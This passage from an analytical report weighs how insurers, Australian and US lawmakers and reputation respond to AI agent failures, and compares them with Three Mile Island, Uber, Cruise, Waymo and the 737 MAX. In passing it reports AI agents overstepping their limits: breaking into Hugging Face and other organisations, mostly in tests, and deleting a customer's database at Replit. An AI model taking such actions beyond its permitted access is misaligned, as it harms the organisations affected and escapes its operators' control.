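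Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warned that conventional policies were never built for agents. The article appeared on July 15, six days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The break-ins gave insurers a new reason to review their policy wording. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, and that most insurers were clarifying how existing terms applied. One difficulty is that when an agent causes damage using access its owner deliberately gave it, the event may not fit the policy's definition of an attack, because there is no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

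Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that by November insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it, and that many companies had lost cover without realising. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits from a shortage of cover. According to Stewarts, exclusions that would leave a victim like Hugging Face without cover are not yet common in cyber policies, but insurers are readier to exclude AI from general liability policies, which might otherwise pay when a company's own agent harms a stranger.

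Policies can also differ greatly in how they count an agent's actions. Suppose a policy pays losses above a deductible of $1 million per event, up to $10 million, and an agent does $500,000 of damage to each of 20 customers. If the insurer counts this as one event, the policy pays $9 million of the $10 million loss. If the insurer counts 20 events, each loss is below the deductible and the policy pays nothing.

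Whether a company can get insurance depends partly on its controls. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a customer's AI model for weaknesses and compares its risk management with international standards before offering a policy. It refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis. It is less clear whether the price depends on supervision. Insurers have few past claims, which would make it hard to calculate a discount for companies whose staff read approval prompts.

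Without the discount, insurance can make a company less careful. If the premium equals the company's expected cost, it is 2 for the unsupervised agent and 0.2 for the supervised one, so supervision saves the company 1.8, as it did without insurance. If the insurer can't tell the two agents apart and charges the same for both, supervision saves the company nothing. An exclusion restores the saving. If the company knows it has lost its cover, the possible bill of 100 may also frighten it into supervising, even though the expected cost is only 2.

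### Australia, the White House and Congress

Governments can raise a company's share of the cost, or they can limit deployment directly. The table sorts the main responses by these two effects. None of the three US bills is law.

| Response | Effect on the company's share | Direct limit on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's planned law | Higher, through mandatory reporting and penalties | None announced so far |
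| White House accord | Almost none | None that is binding |
| FRONTIER Act | Somewhat higher, through audits and incident reports | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Little, since it works mainly through licensing | Approval before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Much higher for developers, through liability to third parties | Safety standards, power to block release and possible limits on growth in capabilities |

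Australia's response is the most directly connected to a particular failure. After a review of the Medicare breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the law in 2027. The government is also considering new criminal offences, possibly including one for failing to prevent serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims. Mandatory reporting raises the company's share of the cost because victims cannot claim compensation for a breach they don't know about.

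The White House accord that leading developers signed in September is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The White House has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A later failure could cost a company more if a court saw that the company had ignored the auditors' written warnings.

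A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require incident reports and have licensed outside organisations assess developers' practices. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". That version would also have blocked some state rules. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, revised it to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

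Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, even if they were willing to pay for any damage. Schiff argues that voluntary rules cannot withstand competition between developers.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as public deployment, which would cover the use that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face would probably not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

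This liability rule goes against the recent trend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable, and that the main state bills that followed focused on transparency. According to Tam's *United States*, California has since required large developers to report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

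All three federal bills are aimed at developers of the most advanced models. They would do little about an insurer that lets an AI claims agent issue refunds unchecked. Making the developer pay for an agent's mistakes could even make the insurer less careful, even though the insurer decides which accounts the agent can reach. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write guidelines on how organisations should track and monitor their agents. Courts could then use the guidelines to decide what counts as reasonable care.

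Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changes. Trump has also resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

### Whether reputation already makes companies careful

A company that pays little in damages may still lose customers, staff or political support. If these losses are large enough, it has a reason to be careful even without a new law.

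Let *r* be the reputational loss, in millions of dollars, that the company in the example would suffer if its agent failed. With this loss included, supervision saves the company 0.018 × (100 + *r*) million dollars a year, which exceeds the $2 million cost of supervision if *r* is more than about 11. If supervision were not available, *r* would have to exceed 150 before the company gave up the agent. The potential loss of reputation can therefore be large enough to make a company supervise its agent but far too small to make it stop using the agent.

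Replit and Amazon fit this pattern. Both tightened their safeguards without waiting for a court ruling, and both kept using agents. Replit's revenue kept growing, so any customers it lost were too few to show in that figure. But it may have kept the others partly because it fixed the fault.

The developers' behaviour also gives the argument some support. OpenAI paid for extra monitoring and gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model, although no court had ruled against either company. They may also have feared lawsuits, new laws or the harm itself. OpenAI has a further reason to keep Australia's goodwill. Projects involving OpenAI and Anthropic were awaiting clearance there, and the breach may lead planning authorities to ask whether an AI company benefits the community before they approve data centres, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to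 AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

The argument is weakest for failures that nobody outside the company sees. Google disclosed its three break-ins only after a newspaper asked, and OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already found. A company that expects bad publicity has a reason to prevent failures, but also a reason to hide them. Australia's planned law would give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, so that hiding a breach would be worse for them than admitting it.

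## What accidents did to the use of other technologies

Companies and consumers have used AI agents widely for only a year or two, so any slow effects of agent failures may not have appeared yet. Nuclear power, driverless cars and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner have longer records. After crashes, Uber and Cruise stopped running their driverless cars and Boeing stopped delivering the 737 MAX, but driverless taxi services kept growing, as did air travel until the pandemic. US electricity companies stopped ordering reactors altogether, but they had nearly stopped before the industry's best-known accident.

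### US reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that the accident injured nobody but calls it a major setback. People often blame it for ending the construction of new reactors in the United States. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the yearly figures.

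| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed to run at year's end | Nuclear output (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 84 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 | 114 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 | 173 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 | 191 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 | 251 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 | 276 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 | 255 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 | 251 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 | 283 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 | 577 |

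Reactor orders fell by 95 per cent in the five years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By the end of 1978, electricity companies had cancelled 53 reactors, 43 per cent of the 124 they cancelled up to 2003. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put the share at about 40 per cent and add that companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

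Koomey and Hultman put more weight on economics. Electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that takes 23 years to double demand. Power companies that had aimed for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand had 35 per cent more by 1975. Interest rates then rose to around 20 per cent, which is ruinous for a project that takes many years to build. Reactors also became more expensive and fell behind schedule in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

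The accident had a clearer effect on reactors that already existed or were under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, temporarily shut down other reactors from the same manufacturer. It issued no full-power licences in 1979, after issuing four in 1978. Nuclear output fell 9 per cent between 1978 and 1980, even though there was one more reactor. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants. Output passed its 1978 level in 1982 and had doubled by 1990, because companies were finishing reactors they had ordered long before. The use of a technology can therefore keep growing for years after customers stop ordering it.

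Nobody can say whether orders would have recovered without the accident. Interest rates fell during the 1980s, and some companies might then have ordered plants again. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, acknowledge that safety fears added to public opposition to new plants. The accident may have helped keep orders at zero, but it did not cause the earlier fall from 42 to two.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

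On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee supervising the car had been looking at a phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one the previous autumn, which let it run more cars. The board partly blamed Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency.

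Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the fatal crash in Arizona, a week before the state's governor suspended its permission to test there. In May it closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45.

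AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* says the crash forced other companies to slow down too, but gives no figures. At least one competitor, Waymo, still began charging passengers in the Phoenix area that December, though it kept an employee behind the wheel.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2023), allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. On October 2 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, discovered it only by watching the video. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

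California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*) and never resumed paid driverless rides. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand (GM, 2024). GM did not mention the crash, but the suspension probably contributed to that competition, because Cruise spent more than a year off the road while its main competitor grew.

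Driverless taxi service as a whole kept growing. In California, driverless taxis covered about 672,000 miles in passenger service from June to August 2023 and more than a million from September to November, even though Cruise was absent for the last five weeks. By late 2024 the three-month total was above two million, according to the CPUC. By September 2025 passengers were traveling nearly five million miles a month, all of it with Waymo, according to Our World in Data.

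Waymo's monthly figures show a possible slowdown. *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership*, which reproduces the regulator's data, shows that paid trips in California rose only from 56,499 in October 2023 to 56,905 in November, the first full month without Cruise. Trips rose by 62 per cent over the next five months, then almost quadrupled in the five months after that. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so a shortage of willing passengers can't explain the slow growth that winter. Waymo may have expanded more cautiously after what happened to Cruise, or it may have had too few cars.

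The table shows Waymo's paid trips across the United States. The figures come from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, Mathews's *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024), the Waymo ridership article cited above, and InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

| Date | Paid trips a week |
|---|---|
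| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

Trips doubled in the 11 months to March 2026. At that rate they would have reached about 830,000 by November. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had set a goal of a million by the end of 2026. The figure of "more than 500,000" may be an old round number that Waymo has not updated. If it is current, Waymo's growth has slowed sharply in a year of repeated safety problems.

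In May Waymo stopped freeway rides in four cities because its cars kept driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software. The problem recurred in the autumn. On November 11 the DMV barred the cars from California's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The latest incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but continued service on ordinary streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. A regulator can evidently restrict a product whose overall record is improving if one fault keeps recurring.

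### The 737 MAX after each of its crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

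An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and Europe on March 12. The FAA did not ground it until March 13, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link with the Lion Air crash. American and Southwest kept flying their MAX aircraft until the FAA ordered them to stop.

After the Lion Air crash, people could still blame poor maintenance and the pilots, and investigators later found faults in both. That explanation became much harder to believe when a second nearly new aircraft crashed within five months after a similar flight path. The number of deaths cannot explain the stronger response to the second crash, since the Lion Air crash killed more people.

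The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, with changes that included making MCAS compare two sensors. Boeing's deliveries of 737-family aircraft fell from 580 in 2018 to 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020, then rose to 263 in 2021 and 387 in 2022. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders in 2020, but the pandemic had emptied their aircraft, so the crashes explain only part of the cancellations. Orders soon resumed, with Ryanair ordering 75 more in December 2020 and United ordering 200 the following June.

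Airlines had few alternatives to the 737 MAX. Airbus, the only other large maker of comparable aircraft, had sold its competing model years ahead, and an airline with 737 pilots and spare parts would have had to retrain the pilots and buy new parts. The failure still did serious harm to Boeing, and Airbus has delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year since 2019. Passengers mostly kept flying, and worldwide air travel grew by about 4 per cent in 2019, the year the 737 MAX was grounded.

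In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Within a day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It let them fly again about three weeks later, after inspections.

### Four conditions that might make a failure matter

These cases suggest four conditions that might make an accident more likely to slow a technology's use: identifiable victims, a regulator able to stop that use, a ready substitute, and a cause that investigators can trace to one design.

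| Event | Victims | Regulator able to stop use | Ready substitute | One design at fault | What slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None injured | Yes | Yes: other power plants | Partly | Reactors in use or being built |
| Uber, 2018 | One killed | Yes | Yes: human drivers | Yes, plus poor supervision | Uber's testing |
| Cruise, 2023 | One injured | Yes | Yes: Waymo and ordinary taxis | Yes, plus poor reporting | Cruise, for good |
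| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | None in the latest cases | Yes | Yes: ordinary streets | Yes | Freeway rides |
| Lion Air MAX, 2018 | 189 killed | Yes | Few | Suspected | Very little |
| Ethiopian MAX, 2019 | 157 killed | Yes | Few | Yes | The MAX, for 20 months |
| Alaska MAX 9, 2024 | None killed | Yes | Few | Yes | One version, for three weeks |

Deaths or serious injuries are neither necessary nor sufficient to halt a technology's use. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 after an accident that killed no one, but it had let the whole MAX fleet keep flying after an earlier crash killed 189 people. The longest halts, at Uber, Cruise and Boeing, did all follow a death or a serious injury.

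A regulator had the power to act in every case, so comparing the cases cannot show what would have happened without one. American and Southwest provide better evidence. Both airlines had experienced safety staff, yet they kept flying an aircraft that China and Europe had already grounded, which suggests that they would not have stopped so soon on their own. Uber did stop before Arizona acted, but it was only suspending tests, whereas the airlines would have lost paying passengers.

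Tracing an accident to one product's design makes that product much easier to stop, as the different responses to the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes suggest. But it also protects the rest of the industry, because competitors can truthfully say that they don't use that design. When California suspended Cruise, for example, it let Waymo keep operating.

After an accident, the effect of a substitute on the use of a technology depends on whether the substitute belongs to the same technology. Cruise's passengers could take a Waymo, so Cruise's failure did not have to reduce driverless travel. An electricity company that gave up on a reactor could build a coal plant or, if it had spare capacity, build nothing, and either choice meant less nuclear power in the future. Buyers came back when there was hardly any substitute, as with the MAX.

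Demand before the accident may have mattered more than any of the four. Waymo was growing quickly when Cruise failed, and airlines wanted more aircraft than Boeing and Airbus could build, but reactor orders had already collapsed. An accident seems much more likely to end demand for a technology when that demand is already falling.

### How the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 compare

The agent failures had identifiable victims, but these were mostly organisations, such as Hugging Face and Replit's customer, that lost data or staff time. No known case involved a death or serious injury, and most people picture a deleted database less vividly than a woman under a taxi.

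No US regulator could order an agent out of use as the FAA grounded the MAX, and the bills that would require approval for new AI models are only proposals. Developers had to halt their own work, as Uber did. OpenAI halted its own research jobs after the Hugging Face breach and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. No such order stopped customers from using products already on sale.

Agents had many substitutes, and the easiest to switch to were other agents. Businesses moved their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks as new models came out. A customer who lost confidence in one developer could also switch to another, as Cruise's passengers could, and total use of agents would hardly change. Customers could also go back to doing the work by hand, but that was much more expensive.

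The evidence on design is mixed. Replit's failure had a specific cause, an agent with access to live data, and Replit corrected it by separating the databases. The break-ins involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which should have made it harder for any of these companies to present the problem as a competitor's. Of the features of the 2026 cases, this is the most likely to count against agents in general. But nearly all the break-ins happened in tests, and several came from one contractor's test set-up, so customers could plausibly think their own agents were different.

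By this comparison, agents in 2026 resembled driverless taxis after the Cruise accident more than nuclear power after Three Mile Island, because demand was growing, customers could switch to a competitor, and companies could at least partly correct the causes of the failures. Such failures are likely to hurt particular products and lead to tighter limits on particular tasks, but have little effect on total use. The figures on business and consumer use are consistent with this, though they don't rule out a modest slowdown.

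Seven events in three industries cannot establish a general rule. Four conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 16 ways, and the table contains only a few of them. A capable regulator existed in every case, so the table does not cover the situation closest to that of agents in the United States, an accident without one. The cases are also famous, and accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget, so the list probably exaggerates how often accidents lead to change.

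Agents differ from all three technologies in ways that could make failures slow their use either more or less. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. A developer can change an agent's software in a day, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX back into service. The same mistake can also occur at thousands of companies that use the same model. If a failure of that kind killed people, the records of Cruise and Waymo would be a poor guide to how customers and governments would respond.
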